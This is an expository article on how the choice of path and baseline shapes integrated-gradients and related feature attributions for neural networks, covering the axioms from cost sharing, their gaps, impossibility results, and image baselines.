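# How the choice of path and baseline shapes explanations in a neural network's representation space

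## What a path and a baseline do in an explanation

Feature attribution methods explain an output of a neural network, such as an image classifier's score for the label "dog", by dividing it among the network's inputs or internal parts. Each pixel, word or unit gets a number, called its attribution. Most of these methods compare the network's state on the input with a reference state, called the baseline, which represents "absent" or "neutral". Many of them also follow a continuous route, called the path, from the baseline to the input. The analyst chooses both the baseline and the path, so two analysts can explain the same output of the same network differently without either making a mistake.

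Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another for the next layer. The list at one layer for one input is called an activation, or representation. An activation of 1,000 numbers is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, the activation space of that layer. The mathematics of attribution is the same for inputs and activations, so let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be either one. Its coordinates are called features, and F is the function that the rest of the network computes from x, with a single number as its output. The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of F when only xᵢ changes, and the gradient is the list of all these slopes.

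### Adding up slopes along a route

A first attempt at attribution might multiply the slope for each feature at the input by the feature's change from its baseline value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) shows how badly this can fail, using the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. The firm's expenditure is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. Between two quarters, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so expenditure rises by 86, from 4 to 90. The slopes at the final values give attributions of 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5 instead of 86.

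The error can also be an underestimate. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the attribution is zero too, even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. In both examples, the error comes from using the slope at a single point in place of the slopes over the whole distance from the baseline.

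The remedy is to walk the distance in small steps and use the local slope at each one. Let x′ be the baseline, and let γ(t) be a path that starts at γ(0) = x′ and ends at γ(1) = x. Then

attribution to feature i = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ at γ(t)) · (dγᵢ/dt) dt.

The first factor is how sensitive the output is to feature i at that point on the path, and the second is how fast feature i is changing there. A feature that does not change along the path has an attribution of zero, however steep F is in its direction. Sun and Sundararajan note that the speed of travel along a given route does not affect the attributions. When the route is the straight line from x′ to x, the formula gives integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced. Each attribution is then (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the average slope of F with respect to feature i along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300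 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%.

The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the rate at which F changes along the path is the sum over all features of (∂F/∂xᵢ) · (dγᵢ/dt). Integrating both sides from t = 0 to t = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′) on one side, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the attributions on the other. This derivation doesn't depend on the path's shape between its endpoints, so every path satisfies completeness, and completeness cannot be a reason to prefer one path to another.

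Completeness is still a useful check on the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the difference in output and to take more steps if the two disagree. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that completeness generally fails for methods that weight some parts of the path more heavily than others. Attributions also exist only if the integral does. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the example of F = max(x₁, x₂), which has a crease and no partial derivatives where x₁ = x₂, so a path along that diagonal has no attributions.

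### One function, several answers

The simplest function for which the explanation depends on the path is a product, F = x₁·x₂. F is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the explanation has to divide a change of 1 between x₁ and x₂. The slope of F is x₂ in the direction of x₁ and x₁ in the direction of x₂.

On the straight path both features equal t at time t, and each feature's attribution is the integral of t from 0 to 1, which is 1/2. Another path raises x₁ from 0 to 1 first, and then x₂. While x₁ moves, x₂ is still 0, so the slope is 0 and x₁ gets an attribution of 0. While x₂ moves, x₁ is already 1, so the slope is 1 and x₂ gets the whole change, which is 1. If x₂ moves first, the attributions are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

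Changing the baseline also changes the attributions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) keep the input at (1, 1) and move the baseline to (1, 0). F is 0 there too, so the total is still 1, but x₁ no longer changes, and the straight path assigns everything to x₂. The earlier route that raised x₁ first gave the same result because it passed through (1, 0), and no attribution had accumulated by that point.

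The same choices arise outside neural networks. Sun and Sundararajan also give the example of an advertiser whose weekly spending is the number of clicks times the price per click. Suppose clicks go from 100 to 200 and the price from $1 to $4, so spending rises by $700. If the clicks change first, they account for $100 of the rise and the price for $600. If the price changes first, the clicks account for $400 and the price for $300. The straight path attributes $250 to the clicks and $450 to the price. Last week's figures are an obvious baseline, but the accounts don't settle the order in which the clicks and the price changed.

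The examples so far use routes on which no feature reverses direction. Without that restriction, the attributions have no bounds. For F = x₁·x₂, a route that goes clockwise round the unit square n times from (0, 0) and then takes the diagonal to (1, 1) gives attributions of 1/2 + n to x₁ and 1/2 − n to x₂, which still sum to 1. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that routes with reversals can produce negative attributions even when F never decreases as any feature increases, and that excluding such routes takes an assumption beyond completeness.

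### When the path matters

How far apart two paths can be follows from a small calculation. Take a tiny rectangle in the plane, with width Δx₁ and height Δx₂, and cross it from the lower left corner to the upper right. One can go right and then up, or up and then right. Only the rightward move contributes to the attribution of x₁. It runs along the bottom edge in the first case and along the top edge in the second, so the two attributions differ by Δx₁ times the change in ∂F/∂x₁ between bottom and top. That change is approximately the mixed second derivative, ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂, times Δx₂. Now fill the region between any two routes with such rectangles and add them up:

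difference in the attribution to x₁ = ± ∬ (∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂) dx₁ dx₂, over the enclosed area.

This is Green's theorem, the two-dimensional case of Stokes' theorem. The total is the same on both routes, so the attribution to x₂ shifts by the same amount as the attribution to x₁, in the opposite direction. For x₁·x₂, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. The diagonal and the route that raises x₁ first enclose a triangle of area 1/2, so the attribution to x₁ is 1/2 lower on that route than on the diagonal. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) conclude in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* that, for products in general, the shift is proportional to the area between the routes.

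The mixed derivative measures interaction, the extent to which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. If it is zero everywhere, ∂F/∂x₁ does not change with x₂ and so depends on x₁ alone. If it is positive around some point, a small enough rectangle there yields two routes with different attributions. Cheng (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, proves the statement for any number of features: on a box-shaped region, and for a twice-differentiable F, the attributions are independent of the path exactly when all mixed derivatives vanish, which is to say when

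F(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

a constant plus a sum of functions of one feature each. A function can be as curved as one likes in each feature separately and still leave the path irrelevant.

Many networks are not twice differentiable because they use ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs and weighted sums computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at creases. The path still matters for such a network because the inputs can interact at the creases, even though the mixed derivatives are zero inside each piece. For example, the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so a single ReLU is enough to compute it. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). On the straight path, x₁ is always the smaller number, so it gets credit for the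 whole change of 1. If x₁ rises first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ moves, so x₂ gets all the credit.

### A linear function still needs a baseline

The simplest function without interactions is a weighted sum, F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Its slopes are constants, so the integral on every path is

attribution to feature i = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

For a linear function, the attributions depend on the baseline but not on the path. Take F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), the attributions are 3 and 2. From (1, 0), they are 0 and 2. From (0.5, 2), which might be the average of some dataset, they are 1.5 and −2, so x₂ now appears to lower the output. Each pair of attributions is correct for its own baseline. Linearity therefore solves at most the problem of choosing a path. This matters for the linear representation hypothesis, a family of claims that networks encode concepts as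 directions or flat subspaces of activation space.

### Shortest paths and what "short" means

For functions with interactions, the analyst has to choose a path, and different paths can pass through very different regions of the space. Ward and colleagues tested this on a classifier with two features. They trained it on 600 points from two clusters that lie along a diagonal, then retrained it after adding 25, 100 and 200 points scattered evenly over the plane. Each time, they explained the scores of 20 points on the diagonal using the original 600 points as baselines, once along straight lines and once by averaging the two paths that change one feature at a time. Without the scattered points, both methods gave the two features nearly equal attributions. With 200 scattered points, the one-at-a-time paths made the first feature up to six times as important as the second, while the straight-line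 attributions stayed relatively stable.

The one-at-a-time routes cut across the empty corners of the plane, where the classifier initially had almost no data and where its output changed most as new points were added. Ward and colleagues recommend the straight line when no more meaningful path is available, since it usually stays closer to the data. In their experiment the data lay along a diagonal, which suits a straight line. If the clusters had formed a crescent, the straight line between its tips would also have left the data. Features that depend on one another cause the same problem, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) warns that attributions that ignore strong dependencies among genes can mislead.

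A natural response is to keep looking for the shortest path but measure length differently. Suppose two villages lie on opposite sides of a steep hill. The straight line over the top is the shortest route on the map, but the way round may be shorter when measured in minutes, because walking uphill is slower. A metric allows for such differences by defining the length of a small step at each point in a space. The length of a path is the sum of its steps, and a geodesic is a shortest path between two points under a given metric. The ordinary flat metric gives a small step the length √(Δx₁² + Δx₂²) at every point, so its geodesics are straight lines.

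In the advertiser's accounts, changing the metric changes the attribution. If we measure changes in clicks and price by ratio, the step from $1 to $2 is as long as the step from $2 to $4. The geodesic from last week to this week is then straight on logarithmic axes and curved on ordinary ones. Along it, clicks account for about $233 of the $700 and price for about $467, compared with $250 and $450 along the path that is straight on ordinary axes. Each path is shortest under its own metric, and both satisfy completeness. So being a geodesic does not justify a path unless the choice of metric is also justified.

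### Inside the network

For inputs, there is often a reasonable choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people assign blame to a cause by imagining its absence, and that most networks have a natural neutral input, such as the black image for object recognition. The choice is already harder to justify for text, where a language network represents each word as a vector and the usual baseline sets those vectors to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that this is not a valid input, but defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

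There is no agreed way to represent the absence of a signal in a middle layer. Switching off the light in front of a camera produces a dark image, but no corresponding action removes the signal from layer 12. Zero activation is only a convention, like zero on the Celsius scale. Suppose a unit's activation is 3 and the next layer multiplies it by 2, so the attribution from a zero baseline is 6. If we add 5 to the unit's activation on every input and subtract 10 from the next layer's constant term, the network's outputs don't change, but the activation becomes 8 and the attribution from zero becomes 16. Sun and Sundararajan require a good method to give the same attributions after such a shift, but they shift the baseline along with the activation. A baseline fixed at zero doesn't shift, so the attribution changes.

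The average activation over a dataset does move with the shift. If the average was 2, the attribution is 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 before the change and 2 × (8 − 7) = 2 after it. But the average depends on the dataset, and it may not resemble any state the network is ever in. Sarpong and Commey observe that the average image in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is a uniform grey. A person can look at a grey square and judge whether it is a sensible stand-in for "nothing", but can't inspect activations in the same way. The activations that a network produces on ordinary inputs may occupy only a curved, lower-dimensional region of activation space, called the activation manifold. Both a baseline and the straight line leading away from it can lie off that manifold, where the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to the slopes that the integral adds up.

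## Integrated gradients and the claim that axioms require a straight path

The best-known argument for the straight path comes from the 2017 paper that introduced integrated gradients (IG). Sundararajan and colleagues based it on axioms, properties that they thought every attribution method should have, because they did not trust experiments to evaluate these methods. One common experiment alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's score falls. But the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, so a large fall may only mean that the network handles unfamiliar images badly. They could not think of an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the network or the altered data.

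*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) argued that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy a certain set of axioms, and that among path methods only the straight line treats symmetric features alike. Others soon repeated the conclusion, including *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which presents integrated gradients as the only method that satisfies the desired axioms. Later work found a gap in the argument for each claim.

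### Axioms from cost sharing

Besides completeness, the argument relies on five axioms. One of them, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The slope at the input violates this axiom in the earlier example, where the function is already flat at x = 2 and the feature therefore gets zero attribution.

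Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues used this axiom to criticize DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a score back through the network layer by layer, using finite differences instead of gradients. The chain rule makes gradients independent of how a network divides its computation into layers, but it generally doesn't hold for finite differences, so these methods can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function.

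Linearity requires that if F = a·G + b·H, the attributions for F are a times those for G plus b times those for H. The dummy axiom requires that a feature F does not depend on gets zero attribution. Symmetry preservation applies to two features if swapping them never changes F. If they have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline, they must get equal attributions.

The 2017 argument does not use a sixth axiom, affine scale invariance, but this axiom matters for repairing the argument. It requires attributions to stay the same when the analyst changes a feature's unit or zero point, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusts the input, the baseline and F to match.

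Most of these axioms come from the economics of cost sharing. Suppose several towns must split the cost of a water system. Town i demands xᵢ, and the system costs F(x). Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 work on game theory led to one solution: raise all demands from zero in fixed proportion and charge each town its marginal cost along the way. This is IG with a baseline of zero, and completeness means that the payments add up to the total cost. In 2004 Eric Friedman proved that any cost-sharing rule that satisfies additivity (linearity for sums) and dummy is either a path method or an average of several path methods.

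Sun and Sundararajan wrote in 2011 that they suspected a result similar to Friedman's theorem held for attribution, but they used it only to guide intuition. The 2017 paper cites Friedman's theorem as proof, on the grounds that cost sharing corresponds to attribution with the baseline fixed at zero.

### What the borrowed theorem assumes

The match between cost sharing and network attribution is inexact. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that Friedman's theorem covers only smooth cost functions that never fall when a demand rises, and only rules that never give anyone a negative share. These conditions make sense for splitting a water bill, but a network's score for "dog" can fall when a pixel gets brighter, and that pixel may then need a negative attribution.

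The difference matters because non-negative shares rule out paths that reverse direction. Lundstrom and colleagues take F = x₁·x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0), and go round three sides of the unit square:

- From (0, 0) to (0, 1), x₂ rises while x₁ is 0. The slope is 0, so neither feature gets anything.
- From (0, 1) to (1, 1), x₁ rises while x₂ is 1, so x₁ gets 1.
- From (1, 1) to (1, 0), x₂ falls back while x₁ is 1, so x₂ gets −1.

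The attributions are 1 and −1, which correctly sum to 0 because F is 0 at both ends. The detour is a path method, so it satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. But no average of paths without reversals can reproduce these attributions, because the only such path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) keeps x₂ at 0 and gives both features an attribution of 0. So the axioms allow methods that the 2017 claim excludes.

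Detours also undermine a smaller step in the 2017 paper, the derivation of sensitivity from completeness. If the baseline and input differ in only one feature and the path has no reversals, the other features stay fixed, so the one that differs must receive the whole change in output. On a detour, a feature that ends where it began can still receive attribution.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if F never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. For smooth functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and the new axiom exactly when it is a weighted average of path methods whose paths have no reversals.

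The proof turns an attribution problem into a cost-sharing problem. It first shifts and reflects the coordinates so that the baseline is zero and every feature increases from baseline to input. The slopes of F are bounded on the box between the two, so adding a weighted sum c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ with large enough weights produces a function that never decreases, to which Friedman's theorem applies. Completeness and dummy fix the attributions of the added sum, and linearity allows them to be subtracted. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to networks with ReLUs, provided that the paths do not run along creases. Without the new axiom, they could not determine whether every method that satisfies the others is an average of paths of some kind.

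The new axiom is mild, and the 2011 paper by Sun and Sundararajan already included a similar one, under which a feature that can only raise the output never gets a negative attribution. But the new axiom has a drawback inside a network. When the input moves along a straight line, a hidden unit's activation can rise and then fall, and Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that paths with reversals can be useful.

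### What symmetry can and cannot fix

Even after the repair, the axioms allow every path without reversals and every average of such paths. Sundararajan and colleagues used symmetry to select the straight line. Their proof sets all features to 0 at the baseline and to 1 at the input. If the path leaves the diagonal, one feature is ahead of another for some stretch of the path. One can build a function that treats the two features alike, changes only along that stretch, and behaves like their product there. Integrating along the path gives the two features unequal attributions for this function, which violates symmetry.

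The proof relies on the two features having equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, noted that the symmetry axiom does not apply otherwise. They define a path that bends more as the difference between the features at either endpoint grows. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is straight because the features are equal at both ends. From (0, 0) to (1, 2), their formula gives x₁ = t² and x₂ = t + t². For F = x₁·x₂, that path attributes 7/6 to x₁ and 5/6 to x₂, while the straight path attributes 1 to each. The curved path still satisfies symmetry. Lerma and Lucas call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines without a justification for another path, but that is an argument from simplicity.

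Curved paths that satisfy symmetry also exist in practice. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) introduces guided IG, which uses the network's gradients to decide which features to move next, and proves that it preserves symmetry. Guided IG does not satisfy linearity, because its path depends on F. The attributions for a sum of two functions therefore need not equal the sum of their separate attributions.

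A stronger version of symmetry does not force the path to be straight either. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn require that swapping two features at both the input and the baseline also swaps their attributions. They satisfy this requirement with a method that uses a straight path for every pair of endpoints except one pair and its mirror image, where the path turns a corner.

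Adding affine scale invariance makes the 2017 result hold for methods that use a single path without reversals. Changing units and zero points can turn almost any baseline and input into (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1), so the path between any two points has to be a stretched copy of the path between those two. All features start at the same value and end at the same value on that path, so symmetry requires it to be the diagonal, and stretching a diagonal gives a straight line.

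### Two averages for the same volume

The restriction to a single path is important. Consider F = x₁·x₂², the volume of a box with height x₁ and a square base of side x₂, as the box grows from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slope of F is x₂² with respect to x₁ and 2x₁x₂ with respect to x₂. On the straight path both features equal t, so the attributions are

x₁: ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3,  x₂: ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3.

Whichever of x₁ and x₂ rises first gets 0, and the other gets 1. Averaging over the two orders gives 1/2 to each.

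This average over all orders is the Shapley–Shubik method, which also comes from cost sharing. It satisfies every axiom so far, including symmetry, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. Symmetry does not rule out either answer, because height and side play different roles in F and swapping them changes it. Paths that reverse direction give still more answers. Lundstrom and colleagues use a path that goes once around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then follows the diagonal. The attributions are −2/3 and 5/3. Stretched copies of this path satisfy affine scale invariance, so that axiom cannot replace non-decreasing positivity.

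Sundararajan and colleagues knew that Shapley–Shubik satisfied their axioms. In the earlier example of the smaller of two numbers, Shapley–Shubik gives 1/2 to each feature, while IG gives everything to x₁. They called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Their objections to Shapley–Shubik were practical. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be changed in 10,000! orders, and one order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network, far more than IG needs. Changing pixels one at a time also produces mixtures of picture and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data.

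Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree exactly when F is a sum of terms, each of which is either a function of one feature or a product in which no feature is raised to a power above one. This is why the straight path's $250 and $450 in the advertiser's accounts match the averages over the two orders. The methods disagree on x₁·x₂² because x₂ is squared.

### What the later proofs assume

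*Four Axiomatic Characterizations* contains four sets of assumptions that single out IG, including the repaired version of the 2017 argument.

| Assumption that singles out IG | What it needs besides |
|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation with affine scale invariance | A single path without reversals |
| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, dummy; for ReLU networks also non-decreasing positivity, or a version of the axiom that allows for creases |
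| A fixed rule for products of powers | Continuity when polynomials approximate F; smooth (analytic) functions only |

Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when F depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For F = (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (1, 3), IG divides the total of 64 into 16 and 48, the required ratio of 1 to 3, while Shapley–Shubik gives 19 and 45. The axiom is convincing if x₁ and x₂ are dollars from two investors in one fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that at first glance it looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining networks.

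Symmetric monotonicity compares attributions per unit of change in a feature. If the slope of F with respect to xᵢ never exceeds the slope of G with respect to xⱼ between baseline and input, the attribution per unit of xᵢ in F must not exceed that of xⱼ in G. A feature that does not change gets zero. This requirement is strong enough to determine the attributions for the volume of the box, x₁·x₂². The slope of the volume with respect to x₁ is x₂², and the function G = x₂³/3 has the same slope with respect to x₂. G depends on x₂ alone, so by dummy and completeness x₂ gets the whole change in G, which is 1/3. Equal slopes require equal attributions per unit, and both features change by 1, so x₁ must also get 1/3 of the volume, rather than the 1/2 that Shapley–Shubik assigns.

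The rule for products of powers comes closest to assuming the conclusion. With inputs measured from the baseline, it divides the output among them in proportion to their exponents: 1 to 2 for x₁·x₂², and 100 to 1 for x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂. Shapley–Shubik would divide the output equally in both cases, and someone who finds that just as fair has no reason to accept the rule. A continuity condition then extends the rule from polynomials to other smooth functions.

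The proofs are sound, but each relies on a premise that a supporter of another method can reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and they use IG's distinctive axioms as a guide to where it is suitable.

### Straight in which coordinates?

None of these proofs addresses a problem that the volume of the box illustrates. One could describe the base by its area, u = x₂², instead of its side, x₂. The volume is then F = x₁·u, still growing from (0, 0) to (1, 1). On the straight path in these coordinates, x₁ and u both equal t, so the attributions to height and base are 1/2 each, whereas the attribution to height was only 1/3 with the side as the feature.

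The difference comes from the path, not from relabelling x₂ as u. Since u depends on x₂ alone, both receive the same attribution along any given path. But a line that is straight in height and area is the curve x₂ = √x₁ in height and side.

Affine scale invariance does not help, because it covers only changes of unit and zero point, not squaring. Symmetric monotonicity gives 1/3 or 1/2 depending on the coordinates. In the new coordinates, the slope with respect to x₁ is u, and the matching function is u²/2, which changes by 1/2 in total. The axioms lead to the straight line in whatever coordinates the analyst uses, just as the flat metric did in the logarithmic accounts.

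Shapley–Shubik gives 1/2 either way, because it uses only the outputs at the corners of the box between baseline and input, and re-expressing one feature doesn't change those outputs. An analyst who cares about this kind of invariance has a reason to prefer it, though it requires evaluating the network at the corners. An analyst who uses IG needs to justify the choice of coordinates separately. This is harder for hidden activations, which lack the customary units that heights and prices have.

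The axioms also take the baseline as given. Each one constrains the attributions for a fixed input, baseline and function, and affine scale invariance only converts a baseline into new units, so the axioms give no reason to prefer a black image to a grey one. This is harmless in cost sharing, where the baseline is zero demand, meaning that nobody has ordered anything. As separate, practical advice, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the network scores near zero and that conveys a complete absence of signal. They concede that an image of random noise conveys this absence as well as a black one does.

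### What complete attributions cannot reveal

Even if an analyst accepts the axioms, the coordinates and the baseline, it is still unclear what the resulting numbers are useful for. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes slightly from its present value. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a doctor may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

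Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and "linear". Here "linear" means that if F is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature gets the same attribution as it would from its own function alone. This is different from the linearity axiom. IG satisfies this condition, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages over feature orders as Shapley–Shubik does and usually draws its baselines from data. Every path method satisfies it too, because a feature's attribution in such a sum is the change in its own function regardless of the path, so choosing a different path does not avoid the theorem.

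An example with one feature shows why it holds. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and we want to know whether F rises or falls between 0.9 and 1.1. The function F = x rises there. Another function rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with slope −1, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness gives both an attribution of 1. Changing F's value at the baseline, while leaving F unchanged near the input, can also produce any attribution.

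In their general theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues fix two possible behaviours of the network near the input and allow any rule for guessing between them from the attribution. They prove that the rule's worst-case chances of being right under each behaviour sum to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

This impossibility result requires two conditions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the small range in question, as a black image or an all-zero input normally does. Second, the class of possible models must contain functions that follow either behaviour inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and for them IG recovers the effect of each feature exactly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) give impossibility results under different conditions,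 the first for very simple functions of correlated features and the second for rankings of correlated features.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what one can infer from the attributions of a method that satisfies completeness and their version of linearity. IG satisfies both, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

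A defender of IG can reply that the method is meant to divide up a change from a baseline, which the local slope can miss. In the earlier flat function, the slope of 0 and the attribution of 1 are correct answers to different questions. Bilodeau and colleagues partly agree, since they trace the failure to completeness, which makes attributions sum to a quantity that has little to do with local effects. The reply is good, but it also rules out common uses of attributions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival, an inference the theorem does not permit.

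Bilodeau and colleagues have some evidence against another objection the defender can raise, that a worst case over all functions may be irrelevant to trained networks. They prove that even in a very simple family, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time for some baseline distributions. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether attributions predicted the network's response. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. On some of the tabular data, plain gradients and two other local methods did much better.

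The image results are weaker evidence against IG in particular, because the local methods did no better than guessing there either. Each feature was a single pixel, which may be too small a unit for any of these methods.

The direct way to answer a question about a feature's local effect is to change the feature and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features, and a network whose output changes no faster than its input, roughly 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of the effects they specify, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method does not extend to whole images.

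Bilodeau and colleagues also varied IG's baseline in their experiments. A baseline of all zeros, the mean of the rescaled tabular data, generally gave worse predictions than a baseline with every feature at its minimum. They see no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong additional knowledge of the data and the network.

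## The black image: how much baselines change attributions for image classifiers

The axioms behind integrated gradients (IG) don't specify a baseline, so the analyst chooses one, usually a black image for image classifiers. IG multiplies each feature's average slope by the feature's change from the baseline. A black pixel is identical to the black baseline, so its attribution is zero however much the network relies on it.

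Consider an image of two pixels, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose a network's score for "killer whale" is 5 − 4x₁ + x₂. The pixel x₁ shows the whale's back and is black, while x₂ shows its white patch. The score is 6, and it would fall to 2 if the back were white. The attributions to the back and the patch are

- 0 and 1 from a black baseline,
- 4 and 0 from a white baseline,
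- 2 and 0.5 from a mid-grey baseline.

Because the function is linear, the baseline alone decides whether the whale's back matters most or not at all.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, showed how the baseline affects attributions for real photographs, using Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black baseline, IG did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale, and with a baseline of any other single colour, it left out the pixels of that colour. They also describe a hypothetical network that predicts a patient's risk from blood sugar and other measurements. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, but IG with a baseline of zeros would give it no attribution.

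These zeros are correct if the question is why the image scores differently from a black one, since the two images share their black pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues accepted this when they introduced IG, because a feature that counts as missing should get no credit. But someone who asks why the network recognised a whale probably wants to know whether its black back contributed.

Cui and Fan (2026) defend the black baseline in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. They argue that people describe the content of an image against an implicit black background, and that zero is the natural starting point for a network because it works with pixel values. They concede that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image, and they propose using those outputs as the output baseline. This is consistent with completeness, but it makes black a particular picture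 to which the network responds rather than an absence of information. Zero also means black only by convention, so if image files used 0 for white, the argument from pixel values would favour a white baseline.

### What each replacement assumes

Other baselines represent missing information differently. A mean image gives every pixel an average colour, so pixels close to that average, rather than black ones, get little or no attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried a "maximum distance" baseline, which moves each colour value to the far end of its range. Every pixel then differs from its baseline by at least half the range, so none loses attribution for being too close to it. But this baseline looks like a photographic negative of the original image and still contains a lot of information about it.

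Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline means assuming that information lies in fine detail. Blurring barely changes pixels that look like their neighbours, so the inside of a smooth object tends to get less attribution than its edges. Using uniform noise means assuming that a missing pixel could have had any colour, independently of the pixels around it. Using Gaussian noise centred on the image means assuming that the pixel's colour is known approximately. Both kinds of noise can match a pixel by chance, which leaves random gaps in the attributions. Drawing baselines from the training data means assuming that the missing pixel would have looked like the pixel in the same position in another real photograph.

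Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-Based Neural Interpretations*, looked for the effects of these assumptions in ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added defects. When they changed the brightness or saturation, IG with a black baseline missed dark parts of objects, such as the hull of a boat. A blurred baseline failed on blurred photographs. On noisy photographs, a noise baseline gave neighbouring pixels of the same object very different attributions. They present example images rather than measurements, but the black and blurred baselines fail on pixels that already resemble the baseline, as expected from the formula.

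A baseline may also not be neutral for the network. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave a network images made up entirely of baseline values and found that it confidently assigned a class to most of them. Choi and colleagues add that a network trained on blurred or noisy copies of photographs can be as confident about a blurred image as about the original. If the blurred image is the baseline, the difference in output that IG divides among the pixels may be close to zero.

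### Three baselines, three rankings

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, compared the effects of baseline and path on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a classifier called ResNet18. They scored each method with DiffID, which combines two tests of whether the pixels with the highest attributions really matter to the network:

- **Deletion** removes pixels from the image, highest attribution first, and records the network's confidence in the class at each step. A good ranking makes confidence fall early, so the area under the curve is small.
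- **Insertion** starts from an image without content and adds the pixels in the same order. A good ranking makes confidence rise early, so the area is large.

DiffID is the insertion area minus the deletion area. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, for example, IG with a black baseline scored 0.256 on insertion and 0.097 on deletion with ResNet18 on ImageNet, for a DiffID of 0.159.

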